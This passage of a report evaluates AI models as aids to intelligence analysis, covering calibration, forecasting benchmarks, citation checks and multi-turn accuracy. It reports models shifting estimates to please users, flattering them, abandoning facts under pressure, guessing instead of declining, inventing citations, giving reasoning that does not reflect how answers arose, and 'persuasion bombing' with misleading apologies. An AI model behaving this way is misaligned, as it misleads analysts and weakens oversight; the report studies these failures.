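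Models of that period were also sensitive to order. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four of them to rank the arguments in a debate by strength. They compared the rankings with those from a formula in which an argument gains strength from arguments that support it and loses strength from arguments that attack it, with stronger arguments counting for more. With plain instructions, the average correlation between the models' rankings and the formula's was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised this to 0.46 on short debates and 0.35 on the jury's arguments in the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The models did worse on long debates and when the arguments appeared out of their natural order, and an argument's length and position affected its rank. An analyst who gives a model several reports could sensibly ask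 again with the reports in a different order.

None of these tests gives a model two reports that have an undisclosed source in common, so they can't show how often a model would go from 33% to 50%.

### Proposing explanations

More recent models are good at thinking of explanations. For *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 988 cases from finished documents, including accident reports, company accounts with analysts' commentary, and research papers. A model removed the conclusions and causal claims and kept the facts. Fifteen models then proposed explanations worth investigating, and another model compared the proposals in pairs on how well they fitted the facts, how insightful and well justified they were and, where a case called for several explanations, how broad and distinct the set was. Human experts who judged 1,500 of the pairs produced almost the same ranking.

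The comparison also included the explanations from the original documents, presented anonymously. Three models beat them overall: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In safety investigations, where the original explanations came from US accident investigators, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat them.

The comparison was with explanations that a model extracted from finished reports, not directly with experts at work, and investigators seldom write down all the ideas they had along the way. The judges also rewarded plausible and useful proposals, whether or not they included the true cause. Still, Yousuf's team had complained mainly that models did not speculate, and the best models now do.

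Zhong and colleagues also let the models choose from 12 structured techniques adapted from an intelligence textbook, including ACH. The effect ranged from a gain of 88 rating points for Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all the models, a model's strength had almost no relation to how the techniques affected its rating. In some cases, the techniques narrowed the list of candidates, although they are meant to expand it. So far, ACH's results with models look much like its results with people.

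Another approach leaves the competing judgements to the analyst. In *GroundWork* (2026), an argument-mapping tool, an analyst writes two rival five-year forecasts and compares each with a collection of documents. Its developers evaluated it through worked scenarios and expert comments, so the tool's effect on accuracy is unknown.

### Models check alarms but trust reassurance

Most evidence reaches analysts through tools and other people, any of which can be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) measured how language models treat a tool's findings. They used computer code, where researchers can know the right answer. They collected short pieces of code with a security flaw, along with the corrected versions, and asked models whether each piece was vulnerable.

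The code came with notes from an analysis tool. Some were true. Some gave false assurance, for example that line 12 checks a number before the program uses it, when line 12 does not. Others were false alarms about a missing check when the check was there. The model could tell whether a note was true by reading the code.

False assurances led models to miss more of the real flaws in code. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flaws when it had true notes, but 64% when it had false assurances about the same lines. Two other models lost 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce the accuracy of any of the 11 model set-ups, and they raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's model at clearing corrected code from 67% to 79%. When a note claimed that a check was missing, the model looked for the check and usually found it. The model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of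 the false assurances.

The model could have caught both kinds of false claim. When the researchers asked it only to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Liu and Gao think an alarm leads the model to check a line, while an assurance leads it to move on. They compare this to the errors of commission people make when they accept a tool's output without checking it.

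If the habit carries over to intelligence work, a model would examine a warning that the exercise calendar was forged, but accept a note that someone had verified it. An agency that fears surprise should worry more about the second case, which a deceiver would aim for. Liu and Gao describe an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which carefully worded descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real flaws from AI reviewers. Cruder attempts could backfire by raising suspicion. Liu and Gao also cite a test by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models, though it used only 100 samples.

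Models can also defer to wrong documents on plain facts. In ClashEval, an earlier test that Liu and Gao cite, models dropped their own correct answer in favour of a wrong document's more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the error was implausible, but the errors in a good forgery are plausible.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. An instruction to treat assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of code, but on a fresh set detection went from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. A separate step worked better. The model first checked every claim against the code, then did its audit with a list of the claims that the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs, detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. For a model from Alibaba, the gain was half as large and could also be chance.

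All 11 set-ups used models from Chinese developers, and nine ran without step-by-step reasoning switched on, so the figures may differ for the leading American models. Code is also an easy case because the model could always read the code, whereas an analyst can't read the other government's plans to check whether an assurance is true.

### When the user wants a particular answer

A model's conclusion can also change when the evidence stays the same. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) invented five years of price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. They built price rises into only three of the six departments, so they knew that the average rise by the end was 4.17%. They gave the same file to 14 models with three different requests. In one, they asked the model to determine the effect of the merger. In another, they wrote "I want to show that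 hospitals raise prices", and in the third, they said the user wanted to show that hospitals did not.

A sound analyst would report the same figure regardless of the result the user wanted. The models that gave the most accurate estimates in response to neutral requests often changed them most when the user pressed for a particular result. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user wanted no effect. Allen and Peterson classify this as a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It is subtle because the user has expressed a wish, not a belief, and the bias appears in the statistics rather than the tone.

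One objection is that "I want to show" sounds like a request for advocacy, and a lawyer's assistant would be right to comply. Allen and Peterson reply that a model may present a result kindly but should not change the estimate. That seems right for analytic work, since a minister who sees only the final figure cannot tell that someone asked for it.

The claim that accuracy and steadiness trade off is less certain. An inaccurate model whose estimates vary at random has no settled conclusion for pressure to shift, so some of the pattern may come from how the researchers measured it. Even without a trade-off, a high score on a neutral test does not mean that a model will hold its conclusion when a question is slanted toward one answer, as policymakers' questions often are.

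### The standards on assumptions and alternatives

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, sets out what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine US tradecraft standards: separating information from assumptions and judgements, and assessing alternatives. The example is a surveillance team following a suspected spy. If the driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report exactly that and cite the original report. It may then suggest that the driver was trying to lose the team, provided it explains why and cites a source on how people evade surveillance. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool must revise its conclusion. Any alternatives it offers must be plausible, and it must state the assumptions behind each one and explain why it found that one less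 convincing.

McMahon reported no test results. He thought tools "may well be able to meet these standards", but doubted that analysts could trust them without seeing how the tools reached their results.

Newer models can, for the most part, produce plausible alternative explanations. In Zhong's test, the best models' explanations compared well with those in expert reports, and each came with evidence or a way to check it. This format is close to the one McMahon wanted, which separates claims from their support.

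AI systems still do not meet his demand for consistency. The hospital estimates changed with the user's wishes, and agents on the revised APEX-Agents test could still solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Their faithfulness to the record is also in doubt, since most of the agent-written papers in Welleck's study failed an integrity check. A model can always write a reason why one alternative is weaker than another, but the reason can be clear and still wrong. Liu and Gao found answers that repeated a tool's false assurance as a fact and gave it as the reason.

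McMahon also asked who owns the analysis, a question that better models cannot settle. He proposed rewording the directive to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. An analyst who has accepted a matrix already scored by a model may find that hard to do.

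## Do AI systems know how confident to be?

An analyst can ask a model how likely it is that the aircraft near the border are there to attack, and the model will give a number, say 20%. It takes a long run of forecasts to show whether such numbers are right, because either outcome in a single case is consistent with a 20% chance. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it puts at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

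Good calibration does not by itself make a forecaster useful. Someone who knows that about 70% of such events happen can say 70% every time and be perfectly calibrated, without helping anyone see which ones will happen. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, takes account of both. It is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

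Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose three analysts forecast the same ten events, of which seven happen:

| Forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for all ten | (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 | 0.210 |
| 95% for all ten | (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 | 0.273 |
| 90% for the seven that happen, 20% for the rest | (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.2²) / 10 | 0.019 |

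The analyst who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which events are more likely. The one who says 95% scores worse than someone who always says 50%, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The analyst who can tell the events apart scores far better than either, despite being slightly too cautious.

Confidence matters for factual questions as well as forecasts. If an analyst asks when a runway opened, there is a correct answer, and a model that lacks it should decline to answer. If the analyst asks whether the air force will attack within a month, nobody knows, and the best answer is a sound probability. Recalling a fact, declining to answer when the fact is missing, and estimating the probability of an uncertain event are separate abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at another.

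### How often do models guess?

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, measures how well models recall facts and whether they decline to answer when they lack the knowledge. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Models answer in their own words and without tools, so they have to rely on what they learned in training.

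Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its wrong answers divided by all its responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). This is roughly how often the model guesses when it does not know, a narrower meaning than the everyday one. In November 2026 the firm put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

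A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not get right, and declined to answer the rest. It does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, a model with a 59% rate gets about 24 wrong and declines 16, while a model with a 4% rate gets about two wrong and declines 38. An analyst who uses the first model sees 84 answers, more than a quarter of which are false, and the text may not show which ones.

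A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Those two figures imply that it gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, so it answered wrongly instead of declining on more than half of the 21 it did not get right. A cautious model has an advantage for analysts that the net score doesn't measure, because they can look up whatever it declines to answer but have little reason to look up a false answer that reads like a true one.

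The hallucination rate also depends on a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% was at high effort, and Artificial Analysis lists it at 4% at medium effort. Developers also use the term for their own measures. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Neither figure can be compared with Artificial Analysis' 59% for the later model.

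### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that is only 10% sure of an answer therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing rather than declining, so it should always guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed this grading for perpetuating hallucination, because it gives models, and the companies that train them, a reason to attempt every question. Training creates the same incentive if a developer rewards correct answers and treats errors and admissions of ignorance alike, because a model that doesn't know the answer can then earn a reward only by guessing.

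If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% sure. For the model that is 10% sure, a guess now scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average. The two imaginary models with 60 correct answers get about 36 and 58. The right penalty depends on the work. If a false statement in an intelligence report does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A model can follow such a rule only if its confidence is well calibrated.

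### Forecasting against the public and superforecasters

No model can look up the answer to a question about the future. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' political and economic predictions and found that most were barely better than chance. He later identified a small group with consistently good records, whom he called superforecasters. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters and the public.

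Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions, half from data series such as share prices and interest rates and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Institute converts the Brier score into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), adjusted for how hard the questions were. Perfect foresight scores 100 and saying 50% every time scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the autumn standings: 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. He adds that a forecaster could score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that did not, so even the best forecasters are a long way from certainty.

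The leading specialised system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and sets the final probability. An analyst who asks an ordinary chatbot will probably get a forecast closer to the public's in accuracy, though *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models only about six months behind the specialised ones.

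In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. An earlier post from the Institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected parity for November. "Indistinguishable" means that the data cannot rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The comparison also depends on an adjustment for question difficulty, because the superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters'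 services, but the Institute also says that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

### Whose judgement is in the number?

A more awkward problem with the market questions is that ForecastBench gives its forecasters the market's own price, which is already a good estimate of the probability. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who just submitted that price would score about 70.9 on these questions. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of the 527 entries with enough results to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

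The Institute also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. Those models lack the specialised systems' tools, so 51.5 is not the limit of what AI can do without a market price. But most questions that reach an intelligence analyst have no public market, and a model's score with a market price is poor evidence of how it would do without one.

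The tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, are a better comparison, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions at the same time and the AI systems cannot see the people's forecasts. In spring 2026, developers and Metaculus entered 173 bots, which forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the professionals, did the same for the ten best bots, and scored the two teams against each other. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots were less accurate. The bots scored −1.25, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

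By the summer tournament, the gap had shrunk to −0.26. Wilson (2026) says in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this is far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The bot team's result depended heavily on which bots were chosen, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

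Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, has changed his mind. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, in August. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and says such results are closer to exhibition matches than strict tests. He thinks the agents do well because they replace intuition with research that people rarely have time for. For a question on Ethiopia's elections, Preseen's agent read the official results in Amharic. De Neufville also says that agents are sometimes too confident, misapply probability and miss connections, as people do.

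Together, the two sources of evidence support the conclusion that, on short-term public questions, the best AI systems now give probabilities about as good as those of the best human forecasters. The Metaculus results are the stronger evidence because they do not depend on a two-year-old human score.

### Keeping the answers out

When researchers test a model's forecasting on events that have already happened, the model may recall the outcome instead of predicting it. Researchers can restrict the questions to events after the model's training data ends, but developers' cut-off dates are estimates, and later stages of training may add newer facts. A model that can search the web may also find the outcome on a page written after the event. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid these problems by asking questions before the event. However, researchers must then wait for the results, and they can't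 run exactly the same test again on a newer model.

Other people's forecasts can also leak into an AI system's. When the Institute showed GPT-4.5 the market prices in an earlier round, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The Financial Times tested an AI system on past US interest-rate decisions, with controls on what it could have learned in training, and found that it did as well as the market. Good Judgment recounts that the system explained one forecast by saying it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Relying on the market is reasonable for a forecaster who wants to be right, but an agency that treated the system as a second opinion alongside the market would be counting the same opinion twice.

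### Why strategic questions are different

Forecasts can be scored only after a question resolves, which favours short, clear questions. ForecastBench allows only yes-or-no answers. Dominus found that in about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders thought the outcome was nearly settled. Good Judgment adds that no benchmark tests deciding what to ask, and reports that in its own trials AI systems wrote ambiguous questions and assumed data that did not exist. A forecasting tournament could include a question about whether the air force will fly from certain bases next week, but not one about what the government hopes to achieve by moving the aircraft, where the answer might stay secret for decades.

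Policymakers also ask what would happen if they acted, such as whether the aircraft would leave if the minister issued a public warning. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Institute expect gradual improvement, but in November they still thought the systems were behind top superforecasters. AI systems are also weak at forecasting unprecedented developments, as are people. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Alexander cites this as one example of how top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

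Average scores can also hide a failure to warn of an attack, which is the failure an intelligence agency fears most. Suppose that one military build-up in 100 leads to an attack. A forecaster who says 1% every time gives no warning and gets a Brier score of 0.0099. A forecaster who says 60% before the attack and 10% before each of the other 99 build-ups gets 0.0115, which is slightly worse. A minister would surely prefer the second forecaster. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly most of the time. That is sound advice for a tournament, but a government planning a surprise attack relies on its target expecting the status quo to continue.

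### What readers take from the wording

A model's confidence is of little use if the reader comes away with a different impression. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) gave people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer before putting it into prose.

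People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations so that the expressions of doubt matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The model's internal confidence therefore contained useful information about its uncertainty that its usual explanations did not convey.

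The experiments used multiple-choice and short-answer questions and older models, so the effect may be larger or smaller for an analyst reading a current model's report. The cause could easily persist, because models can write just as fluently when they are uncertain. US tradecraft standards define "likely" as a 55–80% probability, but a chatbot's "likely" has no fixed meaning unless the user supplies a scale. Asking for a percentage avoids the vague wording, but long, well-written reasoning beneath it could still leave a reader more confident than the percentage warrants.

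## Can an analyst find an AI system's errors by checking and questioning it?

An analyst who doubts an AI system's report can check its claims against the source documents or question the system about them, as a supervisor might with a junior analyst's report. Checking can catch many errors, but questioning is less dependable because the questions can change the system's answer.

Checking a citation properly means finding out whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the system based its conclusion on it. Software can check the first fairly well, but an analyst may have no way to check the last.

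### Does the source exist?

A language model can generate a reference the same way it generates any other text, so a plausible title or web address may be made up. Invented material has already appeared in official documents, including a British police report mentioning a football match that never took place.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answer to 100 research questions. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the address as hallucinated if the archive had no copy of the page. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the addresses were dead and 3–13% had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so some of the addresses counted as hallucinated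 may have belonged to real pages that it missed.

Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. Together they hallucinated 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with web search. But most of the agents' addresses came from Google's agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and hallucinated 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. Google's agent also gave the most addresses, about 113 per question, so a long list of references doesn't show that a system was careful. At three minutes each, an analyst would need more than five hours to open them all.

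The share of dead links also varied by subject. In a second test, with questions from experts in 32 fields, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% in health care.

Dead links in AI-generated citations are largely fixable. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that checks whether a link works, and let them correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits, but most of those pages existed. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged. An intelligence agency could similarly check cited report numbers against its own archive, since it would know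 which documents exist.

### Does the source support the claim?

An AI system can cite a real source that does not support its claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that write investment research, found that readers could not verify 10–20% of claims from the sources cited for them. One report stated that the UK's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the report's cited source, the authority's own page on the case, gives the closing date as 3 November. The organisation, the case and the link were all real, so only someone who read the page would have caught the error.

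Another report correctly gave the price of a software company's takeover as $35 billion, but cited a page that had never existed. A claim can therefore be true even when its citation is bad, though the bad citation is still an error. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, grades the two separately. Its grader first judges whether the original citation supports the claim, using only that source, and then whether the claim is true, using any evidence available. The grader rates a source that supports half of a claim as "partial", and doesn't count failure to open a source as evidence against the claim. Analysts could use the same rules, since a reader who knows that a claim is true is easily tempted to accept a citation that doesn't support it.

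Spot checks can easily miss errors. Suppose 10% of a report's citations don't support their claims, and the errors fall at random. An analyst who checks five citations will find nothing wrong 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To have a 90% chance of finding at least one bad citation, the analyst would have to check 22, and finding one would not show where the others are. It makes more sense to start with the citations on which the main judgement depends.

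### Did the source produce the conclusion?

Suppose an AI system reports that an attack is unlikely and cites a calendar of military exercises. The calendar exists and shows an exercise that month. The analyst then learns that the calendar is a forgery and expects the system's judgement to change. But the judgement may have come mostly from hundreds of old news articles about this government bluffing. In that case the calendar was never the reason for it, and the analyst could not have known this from reading the report.

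An analyst cannot rely on a reasoning model's written steps to show how it reached its answer. Writing the steps can help the model, but the calculation behind them takes place inside the network, and the text does not record it. A hint in the user's wording, for example, can influence the answer without appearing in the steps. Training doesn't necessarily correct this. Rewarding correct answers does not train the model to describe accurately how it reached them, and rewarding explanations that readers like may produce explanations that are merely convincing. If the analyst asks afterwards why the model reached its conclusion, the model generates a new explanation, which may be no more accurate than the written steps.

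An AI system may also show no reasoning steps for an analyst to check. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. For example, ifeng (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could do this for problems that would take the student about six minutes.

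A better test is to change the input and see whether the conclusion changes. The analyst could remove the calendar, start a new conversation and ask the same question several times, because answers vary between runs. If the system still calls an attack unlikely every time, it did not need the calendar to reach that conclusion, although other evidence may have suggested the same thing. Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment used this method, varying only the user's stated wish. Checking the models' sources would not have exposed the shift in their estimates, because every request included the same data.

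Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force research project proposed by the 55th Wing's intelligence staff, asks how to verify that AI summaries meet the official standards of objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. It notes that identical inputs can give different outputs and that a model may invent sources. It adds that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved like that. The project page reports no results. Traceability is the easiest of the three standards to test, because a reviewer can follow each claim back to a document, while objectivity would require tests like the hospital one.

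### When the facts arrive one at a time

Analysts seldom put everything into one message. They ask a question, read the answer, remember something relevant and add it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects accuracy. They took 600 tasks that fit in a single message, such as writing code, querying a database or summarising documents, and split each across several messages. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long he will take to get ready, then supplies the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, when the right answer is five.

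The team ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Scores were on average 39% lower when the models received the facts gradually. The new wording accounts for little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message.

The main problem was inconsistency. The models' best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. The two reasoning models did no better than the others, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions.

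The team also tested whether repeating the facts would help. These are GPT-4o's scores on four of the six tasks:

| How GPT-4o received the facts | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 93.0 |
| The same facts as a list in one message | 90.9 |
| One fact per message | 59.1 |
| One fact per message, repeating the earlier ones each time | 65.3 |
| One fact per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

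Even with every fact restated at the end of the conversation, the model did much worse than one given the same list in a new conversation. The natural remedy is to collect the facts and start a new conversation, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the researchers recommend this too.

The simulated user was another language model that supplied exactly one fact per message, which few people would do. In other ways, the simulation was easier for the model than a real conversation. The user always provided every necessary fact in the end and stayed on the subject, and the conversation stopped as soon as the model got the answer right, whereas an analyst isn't told when an answer is right. Laban and colleagues therefore think the loss in performance is probably larger in real use.

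### Have newer models improved?

Newer models have only partly fixed the problem. The Decoder reports that when Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The largest gains were in Python programming, where some models lost only 10–20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models. When the facts arrived gradually, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 14 points out of 100, Grok 4.5's by 16 and GPT-4o's by 19. These are differences in points, so they can't be compared with the 33%. Grok 4.5 scored highest when it received all the facts at once, but its score didn't fall the least, so a model's rank on ordinary benchmarks is a poor guide to how much its performance will drop in a long exchange.

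Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies were misleading them. They replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected the answer in 51% of the conversations that had failed, but made it wrong in 15% of those that had succeeded. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Still, an analyst who can't tell whether the original answer was right risks losing a correct one by removing the earlier replies.

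Errors can also arise when the system has to search for documents. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions that each required facts from several documents across several messages, and tested ten models, again including GPT-5.6 Luna, with seven search methods. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all of the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Sometimes the user's partial clues made poor search terms. At other times the system found the right documents over several turns but the model still failed to combine them, the same weakness found in AA-Briefcase.

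Evidence from real conversations is scarcer. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used threads of questions from real patients, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this is weaker evidence than the matched tests. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The trend suggests that those models' scores fall less, though they probably still fall somewhat.

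### Models that give in

An analyst who suspects an error will often just object. Because of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, the analyst can't safely conclude that an answer is right if the model keeps it after an objection, or wrong if the model withdraws it.

Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that repeated objections could lead a chatbot to endorse an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. One of them, Tianyu Jiang, described models that refuse at first but give in after a few turns, according to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026). The university says that AI companies have since made substantial changes to address this. But a study from UNESCO and University College London, reported in November by BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026), found that users could quickly persuade popular models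 to abandon established facts about the climate, which suggests that the problem remains. Neither report gives a rate for current models, so it is hard to tell how much the companies' changes have helped.

To see why the rate matters, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. When the analyst asks "Are you sure?", it withdraws 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 32 of the 80 right ones. The model is more likely to back down when it is wrong, but an analyst who accepted every withdrawal would discard 32 right answers to remove 12 wrong ones. After a withdrawal, the chance that the original answer was wrong rises only from 20% to 27%. In Heuer's terms, the withdrawal is consistent with the original answer being either right or wrong, so it does little to help the analyst tell which.

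Users also have trouble noticing sycophancy, because they like it. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford compared 11 models with people answering the same requests for personal advice. The models told users they were right 49 percentage points more often than the people did, according to Prism Agenda (2026). In an experiment with 2,405 participants, those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right and trusted the model more. The disputes were personal, and analysts may care less about flattery about their assessment of a runway than about a quarrel with a friend, but a user's trust in a model still doesn't measure its independence.

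### Models that argue back

A model can also hold its position when it should not. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that 244 consultants took part. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers focused on 72 who tried to validate the model's output and logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

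When these consultants asked for justification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 usually defended its recommendation. It first added statistics and analysis to support its original answer. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, complimented the consultant and promised to be more transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm professionals and lead them to override their own judgement.

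The study is good evidence of how GPT-4 replied, but weaker evidence that the replies did harm. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants changed a correct view because of them. Stephen Downes, a writer on education technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor, and nobody would call that manipulation. This is a fair objection, because defending an answer is a fault only if the answer is wrong or the defence ignores the criticism. The apologies are harder to excuse, because a consultant who reads "You are correct in your assessment" could reasonably think that GPT-4 has changed its analysis when it has changed only its tone.

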